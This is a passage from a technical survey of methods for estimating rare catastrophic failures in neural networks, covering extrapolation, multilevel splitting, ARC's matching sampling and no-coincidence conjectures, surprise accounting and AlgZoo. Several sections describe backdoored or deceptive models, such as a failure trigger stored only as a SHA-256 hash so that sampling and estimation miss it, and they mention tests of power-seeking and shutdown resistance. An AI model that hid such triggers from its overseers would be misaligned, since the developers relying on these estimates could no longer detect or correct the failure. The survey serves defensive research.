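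The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were typically off by a factor of at least 3,000. The method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the values of $\psi$, which gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

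A single sentence poorly represents harmful answers in general, because the same instructions can be worded in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checking them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, though sampling 100 answers can only measure fairly large risks. They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether some system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) would make a model seek power or resist shutdown. Their forecasts were again more accurate than the bell curve's forecasts on individual questions.

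Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates of $q(x)$ in place of the fixed sentence. In their forecast, they measured $q(x)$ on 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the prompts in the second group were not very new. They also used the measured distribution directly, without fitting a tail, so they could not have predicted a risk higher than any they had measured.

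Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Even then, the ten riskiest prompts in a test help predict the risk of worse prompts only if those are risky for similar reasons. A model with a secret trigger could behave perfectly on every tested prompt, and the fitted line would give no evidence of the trigger.

### Reaching a rare input in stages

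In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimated the frequency of rare inputs in computer vision using multilevel splitting. They applied this staged method to the inputs themselves, whereas Parulekar and Liu later applied it to a language model's activations. At each stage, Webb and colleagues usually kept the best tenth of 10,000 inputs, ranking images, for example, by the gap between a wrong label's score and the right label's score.

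One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide and checked 500 properties the network should satisfy. Formal verification had shown that 172 of these properties had counterexamples. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, while ten billion naive samples found none for eight of them. A typical run of splitting took three seconds, compared with three minutes for naive sampling. On image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, splitting's estimates agreed with those from naive sampling wherever failures were common enough to measure that way.

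Webb and colleagues also tracked the failure rate of a digit classifier while training it to resist small changes to its images. After about 20 rounds, the classifier's resistance to changes three times as large as those in training began to fall. They could see this from the estimated failure rate, but calculating the training method's certificates for the larger changes took too much memory.

### A failure that no search can find

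Importance sampling and splitting work only if they can find or provoke failures. The extrapolation methods can work without observing the original model fail on the inputs that matter, but they assume that a trend continues. Neither approach works on a cryptographic hash function.

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function with a 256-bit output. Suppose a model fails only if the SHA-256 hash of its input equals one particular string stored in its weights. As with the hash that had to begin with a hundred zeros, nobody knows a feasible way to search for a failing input. But an estimator that recognises the calculation in the weights can treat the bits as independent, and if the input distribution does not favour particular hashes, it correctly arrives at

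$$p \approx 2^{-256} \approx 10^{-77}.$$

Gradients do not help a search here, because changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the hash in no useful pattern. Splitting could use the number of matching bits at the start of the hash as its score, but a slight change to an input produces a completely new hash. With Webb and colleagues' settings, each stage tries about ten million moves, so the search would stall after roughly 24 of the 256 bits. An unsafe version that skipped the check would fail often, but the original model never fails on the sampled inputs, so all the weights would be practically zero. Jones and colleagues' method would have nothing to extrapolate, because no tested prompt would show any risk.

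An estimate of $10^{-77}$ is no more useful to a developer than an estimate of zero. Reasoning from structure is more useful in practice when the condition is weaker. If the model fails whenever the first 40 bits match, the probability of failure is about $10^{-12}$. That is high enough to matter in heavy use, but observing one failure would take about a trillion runs.

Relying on the structure can also make the estimate wrong. A saboteur could choose a secret sentence and store only its hash in the model. If that sentence makes up $10^{-12}$ of the input distribution, the true failure probability is at least $10^{-12}$, and an estimate of $10^{-77}$ is too low by at least 65 orders of magnitude. The weights would look the same as if the stored string were random, so correcting the estimate would require information about how the string was chosen.

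## How accurate such estimates can be

A network's weights determine its failure probability, but probably no method can calculate it accurately for every network, because some networks encode problems that no known fast algorithm can solve.

### Hard problems inside a network

The Alignment Research Center's tail-risk post gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies a logical formula $F$, like the three-clause formula but much longer. Checking one input is quick. If $F$ has $n$ variables and inputs are uniformly random, $p$ is at least $2^{-n}$ when some assignment satisfies $F$ and 0 otherwise.

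An estimator that was always within a factor of a thousand of the truth would have to return 0 in the second case and a positive number in the first, so it would decide whether $F$ can be satisfied. That problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it could also be used to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

The difficulty is specific to rare events. Ten thousand random runs are enough to estimate any probability to within about 0.01, whatever the network computes, but not to distinguish 0 from $2^{-100}$.

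Eric Neyman gives the example of a function that returns 1 on at most one of $N$ inputs. The probability that it returns 1 on a random input is equally likely to be 0 or $1/N$, so the sensible estimate is $1/(2N)$. This estimate is wrong for every such function, but it is right on average over many of them.

### Random formulas and selected ones

ARC starts from the same idea in its reply to the hardness objection. Suppose we write a formula with $C$ clauses, each containing three different variables, and flip a coin for each variable in each clause to decide whether to negate it. Any given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies the whole formula with probability $(7/8)^C$. The independence estimate is therefore exactly right on average over these formulas, even though calculating $p$ for a particular formula may be infeasible.

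The estimator can do better by using the structure of the particular formula. For a formula with 100 variables and 100 clauses, none of which contains a "not", assuming that the clauses are independent gives $p \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. But every clause is more likely to hold when many variables are true, so the clauses tend to hold together. If we assume independence only among assignments with the same number of true variables, and average over that number, the estimate rises roughly a hundredfold.

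A single variable that appears in 20 clauses and is never negated also matters, because setting it to true satisfies all 20. Accounting for this multiplies the estimate by about 7. ARC suggests combining such corrections by linear regression, which reduces the average squared error over random formulas but sometimes gives a probability below 0 or above 1.

These estimates all treat $F$ as a typical member of some class of formulas, so they can fail badly if someone constructed $F$ deliberately. With 100 variables and 1,000 random clauses, the independence estimate is about $10^{-58}$. But if someone first chose an assignment and wrote only clauses that it satisfies, then $p$ is at least $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, and the estimate is too low by a factor of at least about $10^{28}$.

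But the author knew the secret assignment, and an estimator given the same assignment would not make this mistake. ARC applies this reasoning to neural networks. Training selected the weights, so a process no slower than training had the information needed for a better estimate. ARC wants to start with an estimate that treats the network as random, then update it with all the information that training used. This is a weaker requirement than being accurate for every network.

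This answer works well for failures that training selected, including deliberate ones, but less well for failures that arose by luck. If an untrained part of the network happens to contain a formula with a satisfying assignment, the training record won't show it, and the estimate will be right only on average across networks that might contain such a formula.

### The matching sampling principle

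It is hard to measure whether an estimate is as well informed as training. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center therefore sets a more concrete standard, the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with architecture $M$ and weights $\theta$, with the catastrophe detector attached. It receives a context $c$ and an input $x$, both random strings of bits. The principle is a conjecture with three nested parts:

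- For every architecture $M$, there is an estimator $G$.
- For all weights $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$ that is at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$.
- For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, $G$ satisfies the three conditions below.

The first condition limits its running time to a constant times that of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. The second limits its error:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

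The right-hand side is the average squared error of naive sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator has to be as accurate as 10,000 runs and take about as long as they do. The third condition is that $G$ is mechanistic.

Without the context, the explanation could contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. ARC prevents this by fixing the explanation before drawing the context. A context of 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ possible values, each with its own average output, and an explanation the size of the network is too small to list all these averages. The error condition covers only the average over contexts because a context could contain an arbitrary computer program, and an explanation written in advance would reveal nothing about that program.

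In the random networks that Wu and colleagues studied, the context is all the weights, and the estimator works without an explanation. For trained networks, ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training.

The estimator does not have to check whether the explanation is true. ARC considers a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by pure luck. A short explanation can include the fact that the average is high, but it can't prove it. Requiring checkable explanations would mean multiplying the estimator's time limit by the number of weights, so ARC's preferred version is more practical for a network with a billion weights.

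### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. As with the 20-bit circuit earlier, each tested input changes the estimate only through its own contribution to the average. If a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for an $n$-bit circuit's average output, and the circuit then outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, a mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$, not 1. If the circuit does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator cannot return 1 without that explanation.

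The Alignment Research Center's *Mike's-Eye View* also applies the rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not treat them as correlated in general. It can still choose at random what to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from the result.

An example from number theory shows how this caution can improve accuracy. Suppose each whole number has the value $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value up to $2^{30}$. A random sample of 1,000 numbers typically gives an error of about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator that assumes the values are unrelated starts with an estimate of 0. After evaluating the same 1,000 numbers, it adds up their values and divides by $2^{30}$, so its estimate stays within a millionth of 0. If the values behave like independent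 coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from 0, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate than the sample.

The presumption of independence is unproved here, though it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about the distribution of primes. ARC claims only that whenever such a presumption fails, some further argument would correct the estimate.

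Deduction sometimes improves only a little on sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits uses only the first ten, and its outputs for the 1,024 combinations of those bits look like coin flips. Even with an explanation showing that the other 90 bits don't matter, an estimator still has to calculate the outputs. With time for 512 runs, it can check half the combinations and count the rest as 1/2 each. Its expected squared error is a quarter of that from sampling with the same number of runs. This is why ARC's conjecture is only about matching sampling.

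The principle is consistent with the hardness result because it allows the estimator more time when the tolerance is smaller. To distinguish $p = 0$ from $p = 2^{-100}$, the estimator needs an $\varepsilon^2$ of about $2^{-100}$, and the principle then allows it as much time as $2^{100}$ runs would take.

The conjecture is still bold. ARC considers the case where the context is a random computer program that must stop after a million steps, and the estimator receives no explanation. Because every program has some chance of being drawn, the average error can shrink towards zero with $\varepsilon$ only if the estimator eventually finds the right answer for every program, probably by searching systematically for structure.

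### What the principle guarantees for rare failures

For a single context, suppose the network returns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $p(1-p)$, so an estimate $q$ meets the error condition if

$$(q-p)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,p(1-p).$$

An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of $p^2$. It therefore meets the condition whenever

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \le \varepsilon^2.$$

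If the estimator has to match $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, $p$ is at most $1/(N+1)$. The table shows which estimates are accurate enough to match a million runs.

| True failure probability | Estimates that meet the condition | Largest permitted overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.0099 to 0.0101 | 1% |
| $10^{-4}$ | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 10% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0 to $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | Factor of 11 |
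| $10^{-12}$ | 0 to $10^{-9}$ | Factor of 1,000 |

The result is the same with many contexts, provided the failure probability is below the threshold in each one. An estimator that matches the accuracy of n samples is therefore not guaranteed to be useful for failures rarer than about 1 in n. Sampling itself is worse than guessing zero in that range.

In the earlier example, a deceptive model failed at a rate of $10^{-12}$ and a benign one at $10^{-30}$. An estimator could output zero for both and still be consistent with the results of up to about a trillion runs. Even a complete proof of the principle would not show that anyone can tell these models apart with a practical amount of computation.

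### Why ARC expects more from structured networks

ARC is counting on the estimator to do much better than the principle requires. It reasons that an estimator can match sampling for all possible weights only if it can use whatever structure the explanation describes. Trained networks have a lot of structure, so the same estimator should substantially outperform sampling on them, at least when $\varepsilon$ is not tiny. The detector with three independent conditions shows how large the gain could be.

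This is plausible, but it does not follow from the principle. Any estimator that satisfies the principle can be changed to return zero whenever its result would be below $\varepsilon^2$. The changed estimator still satisfies the error condition up to a small constant factor, but it can no longer report any failure rarer than one in $N$. ARC's hope therefore depends on how the estimator works, and a proof that the estimator matches sampling would not be enough to confirm it.

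Structure that explains a network's ordinary behaviour may also have little to do with its failures. The error condition does not require the explanation to include a rare "lethality" feature if leaving it out changes the average output by less than the permitted error.

The best evidence that an estimator can do better than the guarantee is the threshold test by Wu and colleagues, in which cumulant propagation remained informative for networks with random weights at probabilities thousands of times smaller than $1/N$. For structured networks, the *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

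ARC has also made its claim easier to refute. According to a reply to Matolcsi's series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC no longer accepts that some regularities in a purely computational system can be observed but not explained. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC now expects a mechanistic estimator to predict that figure more accurately than playing a set of games would. If the estimator can't, ARC can no longer excuse the failure by calling the figure an empirical fact with no explanation.

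### Errors that an estimator should not be able to predict

Before ARC adopted sampling as a standard, it tried to define a good estimator by whether its estimates were consistent with one another. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* starts from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that the next argument will raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now.

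The paper illustrates this with the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Without any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the best guess for their sum $Y$ is 90. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Before the second argument is considered, the expected value of the next estimate should also be 90.5. The second argument shows that the second digit is 4, which lowers the estimate to 90. After all 20 arguments, the estimate is 78, which is correct.

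In general, let $\Pi$ be a set of arguments and $\Pi'$ a subset of it. The requirement, which the paper calls iterated estimation, is

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

A second requirement, error orthogonality, is that the estimator should estimate zero correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimate of another. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the second estimate to the first would make the first more accurate.

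Both requirements concern how the estimator predicts its own output. A programmer could therefore satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for such predictions, without making the estimator's other estimates any more reasonable. For the same reason, the requirements put little constraint on what the estimator should return for an ordinary quantity.

The paper therefore tries replacing the outer guess with a true average over a distribution of problems $\mathcal{D}$. For a chosen predictor $X$, an estimator is $X$-accurate if

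$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\big] = 0.$$

When $X = 1$, this condition means that the errors average to zero, as they do when we use $(7/8)^C$ for random formulas. For other predictors, it means that the estimator already makes full use of $X$. Linear regression on a set of predictors always gives an estimator that is accurate for all of them, so the condition looks easy to satisfy.

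This requirement is hard to satisfy even for a simple problem such as estimating the average product of $n$ jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, which means three terms for four variables and about 655 million for twenty. Each heuristic argument supplies part of this sum, and the estimator has to combine the parts without counting any overlap twice. The paper proves that finding an accurate linear combination is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any logical formula. It suggests that other accurate combinations are probably infeasible too.

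Accuracy can also lead to absurd answers. The permanent of a $2 \times 2$ matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ is $ad+bc$. Three independence arguments give three estimates of it:

- $R$, half the product of the row sums
- $K$, half the product of the column sums
- $T$, an eighth of the square of the sum of all entries

If the entries are independent standard normal variables, regression combines these into $0.8(R+K) - 0.4\,T$. When $a = 10$ and the other entries are 0, $R$ and $K$ are 0 and $T$ is 12.5, so the combined estimate is $-5$. The true value is 0, and a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

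A single absurd estimate would be acceptable if a further argument could correct it, but the paper found no natural way to do this while keeping the estimator accurate. For matrices without negative entries, $RK/T$ is never negative, and the paper considers it a reasonable way to combine the three estimates, but it isn't accurate over any natural distribution. The paper therefore rejects accuracy as the definition of unpredictable errors and leaves open the search for a better definition.

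### Whether every surprise has a reason

The matching sampling principle assumes that a suitable explanation always exists. Timothy Gowers attributes a similar belief to his fellow mathematicians, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of $\pi$ turned out to be threes, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this belief into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give two different inputs the same output. The circuit $C$ takes and returns $3n$ bits. The coincidence, called $P(C)$, is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

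There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing an output with the same ending. The expected number of such cases is $2^n$, so the chance of none is about

$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, this is about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

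The conjecture is that a fast algorithm $V$, called a verifier, can recognise such reasons. Like a heuristic estimator, it receives the circuit and an explanation $\pi$. It has to meet two conditions:

- If $P(C)$ is true, some explanation of moderate length makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes $V$ accept.

Because of the 1% allowance, an explanation can fall short of a proof. If the allowance were zero, the conjecture would imply that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most complexity theorists doubt. The allowance also lets $V$ accept circuits that merely had a good chance of satisfying $P$. For example, some circuits leave their first $n$ bits unchanged and scramble the rest. If an input to such a circuit ends in $n$ zeros, only its middle $n$ bits determine whether the output does too. These bits have $2^n$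 settings, each with a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The expected number of such settings is therefore about 1, and $P$ holds with a probability of about 37%. $V$ has to accept the circuits that satisfy $P$, and it may be unable to distinguish them from the rest, so the allowance lets it accept every circuit of this kind.

For its conjecture, ARC first considered circuits that return 1 on every input, but a verifier could check this well enough by testing a few random inputs, without any explanation. Many kinds of random circuit also return the same output almost always, so always returning 1 would not have been a surprising coincidence. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems. Hilton says that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if $P$ turned out not to be rare among them.

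There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those constructed to satisfy $P$ had very obvious structure that explained why they satisfied it. This is weak evidence about large circuits, because small ones have little room for obscure structure. If the conjecture is false for a reason that bears on explanations, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

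Hilton also points out that the principle does not require a reason for every coincidence. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possible coincidences, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, we should expect about ten of them by luck. Similarly, a rare failure in one part of a large network may be due only to bad luck, so an explanation of the network's structure might not reveal the failure.

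### Random neural networks as a baseline

A similar conjecture for neural networks requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a coincidence across many inputs may not be surprising. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works out which networks have this property.

They follow two inputs through a wide network with random weights, scaled so that the activations neither grow nor shrink. If the two inputs give a neuron values with correlation $k$ at one layer, the correlation at the next layer is

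$$\frac{\sum_j a_j^2\,j!\,k^j}{\sum_j a_j^2\,j!},$$

where $a_j$ are the Hermite coefficients of the non-linear function. Two unrelated inputs have $k = 0$, which leaves only the $j = 0$ term. That term is the square of the function's mean under a standard Gaussian, divided by its mean square. The correlation can therefore stay at zero only if the mean is zero.

The ReLU has a mean output of 0.399, so two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In a deep network, the correlation approaches 1, and the network responds to almost all inputs in the same way. If we subtract 0.399 from the ReLU's output, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually approaches zero. The tanh function already has a mean output of zero, so it doesn't need this subtraction.

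Dunbar and Aaronson therefore propose a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. The coincidence is that no input of $1$s and $-1$s makes all the outputs negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, the coincidence does not seem rare enough. There are $2^n$ such inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of all-negative outputs is 1. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of networks would have none. The verifier would then have to accept more than a third of random networks, but it is allowed to accept at most 1%. Checking only half of the output entries would solve this, since the expected number would rise to $2^{n/2}$ and the chance of none would fall to about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$.

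An estimate of such a tiny probability would still depend on treating the outputs as independent. For reversible circuits, other researchers have proved that the dependence between outputs is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson use an approximation for large widths and show only that the dependence in their networks shrinks like a power of $1/n$. Making it exponentially small may require exponentially wide networks.

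## Finding an explanation for a trained network

An estimator that treats a network as random can be badly wrong about a trained one. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, includes one that reads ten numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. It is right 95.3% of the time, though we might guess 10% without looking at the weights, since there are ten possible positions. Training selected the weights for this result, which made many of them depend on one another in ways that would be extremely unlikely in a random network. An explanation has to supply those dependences to the estimator.

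For the three-clause formula, noting which variables the clauses share was enough to correct the estimate without testing any inputs. A large trained network may contain billions of such connections, far too many for the estimator to find in the time available.

### An explanation that nobody reads

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internals, mostly aims for a description that people can understand, even if it covers only part of the network. ARC wants a complete description in a formal language. This description may be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable, because only an algorithm has to use it. In the AlgZoo post, ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for it.

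ARC limits the explanation's length because it wants to build the explanation while the network trains, so updating the explanation should take about as long as updating the weights. ARC also argues that an object whose structure is far larger than the object itself would be an outrageous coincidence.

Nobody has settled what the formal language should look like. ARC's best guess, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mike's-Eye View*, is that an explanation should be a kind of compression. If a set of weights has any unusual property, some program shorter than the weights can reproduce them. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* outlines how an estimator might use this:

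1. Build an estimator that needs no explanation, but works only on programs that cannot be shortened efficiently.
2. Let the explanation be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the network.
3. Check that it does, and apply the estimator to the shorter program.

Suppose two parts of a network contain the same million weights. A program that lists the weights once and copies them is shorter than one that lists them twice, and it shows that the two parts compute the same thing. ARC does not know whether an algorithm could find such a program as quickly as training finds the weights.

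The length of the shortest program that outputs a string is a poor measure of the string's structure, since a random string needs a long program but has no structure. The *Mike's-Eye View* therefore also considers sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member. If we could describe a distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, we could use the methods that already work for random draws.

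Running time matters too. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines its weights completely. But an estimator given only this program would have to repeat the training. The *Mike's-Eye View* suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last, but calls many of these ideas "half-baked".

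### Scoring an explanation by surprise

A longer explanation can usually account for more, so a fair score has to trade length against accuracy. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes measuring both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The surprise of the explanation counts the things in it that had to turn out a certain way for no apparent reason. A yes-or-no fact that could equally have gone the other way adds one bit. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the network's behaviour remains if the explanation is true. An outcome to which the explanation gives probability $q$ adds $\log_2(1/q)$ bits.

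ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs and two halves, each containing seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates. A final gate joins the halves. The circuit outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs, and the task is to explain why.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
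| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output has a 1/2 chance of being "true" and takes one bit to encode. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so noting that the outputs come from an OR gate reduces this to 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of "true" to 78.1%, but the pattern takes 15 bits to describe. On its own, it saves barely more bits than that. Combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two is always "true".

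ARC knows that no better explanation exists, because it built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to select the weights. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, even a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

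Like KL divergence, however, surprise accounting gives little weight to a rare failure. Suppose a circuit with 40 input bits outputs "true" on every input except one. An explanation that leaves out the exception and allows for one failure in $2^{40}$ inputs has only about 41 bits more surprise than a perfect one.

In 2024, ARC planned to find explanations by using gradient descent, the usual training method, to minimise total surprise. It has since moved towards judging an estimate by its squared error for a given amount of compute, which is easier to measure and more relevant to estimating low probabilities.

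### Watching the network train

The *Mike's-Eye View* describes how ARC hopes to put the pieces together:

1. Monitor training, and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert that structure into an explanation for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs, and estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophe.
4. Train the network to reduce the estimate.

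This also requires a definition of good behaviour and a way to handle real data. Mechanistic anomaly detection is optional. So far, ARC has working estimators for some random networks, but only rough ideas for converting structure into an explanation.

Watching a network's structure form during training would avoid the need to recover it from the finished weights, which might be impossible in practice. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were this opaque, no practical analysis of them could reveal a hidden plan. Ordinary training may never produce such weights, but ARC wants a method that would work even in the worst case.

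*Competing with sampling* turns this idea into a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. Let $T$ be a training algorithm that turns a random seed $s$ into weights $\theta = T(s)$. The seed contains every random choice made in training, such as the starting weights and the selection of training data. ARC conjectures that for every $T$ there is an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into an explanation $\pi = E(s)$ and takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$. The error condition becomes

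$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s),E(s),c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big].$$

This condition differs from the earlier one only in averaging over seeds, and the limit on the estimator's running time is unchanged. If $T$ and $E$ both have unlimited computing time, we recover the original principle, in which the weights may be as awkward as possible and the explanation as helpful as possible.

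If finding an explanation takes as much compute as training the network, the developer needs twice as much compute in total, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids catastrophe. But the conjecture allows any constant factor, so proving it would not rule out needing a hundred times as much compute to find the explanation as to train the network.

### Why the estimator may trust the explanation

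ARC lets the estimator rely on information it cannot check, such as a note that training selected a network for its unusually high average output. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the accuracy guarantee, which holds on average over training runs, already covers whatever $E$ produces.

A simple calculation shows how much this information can matter. Suppose the weights take up $k$ bits and each of the $2^k$ possible settings gives an unrelated random function. The most extreme of these functions has an average output about $\sqrt{1.39\,k}$ standard deviations from the expected value. For $k = 1{,}000$, that is 37 standard deviations, so an estimator that treats the function as typical makes a squared error about 1,400 times larger than usual. This gap is why checkable explanations would require the longer time limit.

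Developers who run $E$ themselves can reasonably trust the explanation, but a regulator would be unwise to trust one from a company that wants a low estimate.

### A network with one trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights is for an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into this layer are random, and gradient descent trains only the weights that combine the hidden neurons into a single output. Cumulant propagation may leave out the cumulants that matter here, so ARC works with a polynomial instead.

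Let $f(x)$ be the number that enters the final activation function. ARC approximates $f$ by a polynomial in the $n_0$ inputs, written in the Hermite basis. The coefficients of degree $d$ form a tensor, an array with $d$ indices and $n_0^d$ entries. We can get each cumulant of $f(x)$ by joining copies of these tensors in every possible pattern and adding the results. The cumulants then give the average output.

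The patterns are easy to see when $f$ is purely quadratic. Let the inputs be standard normal, let $S$ be a symmetric matrix and let

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big(x^{\mathsf T}Sx - \mathrm{tr}\,S\big).$$

Its mean is zero, and its next three cumulants are

$$\kappa_2 = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(S^2), \qquad \kappa_3 = \mathrm{tr}(S^3), \qquad \kappa_4 = 3\,\mathrm{tr}(S^4).$$

Each one comes from joining two, three or four copies of $S$ in a ring. When $f$ has terms of every degree, there are infinitely many patterns.

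The estimator therefore needs the tensors and a way to approximate the infinite sum. ARC lets the explanation supply the tensors, which fit in it if the hidden layer is wide enough. For example, with 100 inputs, the degree-3 tensor has a million entries, which is fewer than the ten million trained weights in a network with ten million hidden neurons. ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn the tensors during gradient descent.

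The problem of computing the sum is still unsolved. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the time allowed. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC is looking for faster methods, including ways to drop a pattern as soon as part of it turns out to be negligible. In late 2025, ARC expected the finished algorithm to be complex and possibly slower than sampling in practice.

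### AlgZoo

AlgZoo is a collection of tiny, fully trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. It includes recurrent networks and transformers, divided into four families that are each trained on a different algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | What ARC has achieved |
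|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | A full explanation, and an estimate far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less a full explanation, and an estimate about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | A partial explanation, and no estimate that competes with sampling |

The smallest of the three networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$. ARC built a perfect version by hand, which shows how the network works. After the first number, the neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. After the second, they hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. The network then gives the first position a score of $x_1-x_0$ and the second a score of $x_0-x_1$, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

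The trained version is slightly off. The difference between its two scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that change between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of these regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two they should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the correct diagonal line on each side of the origin. The inputs are standard normal, so every direction is equally likely, and the error rate is about

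$$\frac{2 \times 1/4{,}096}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

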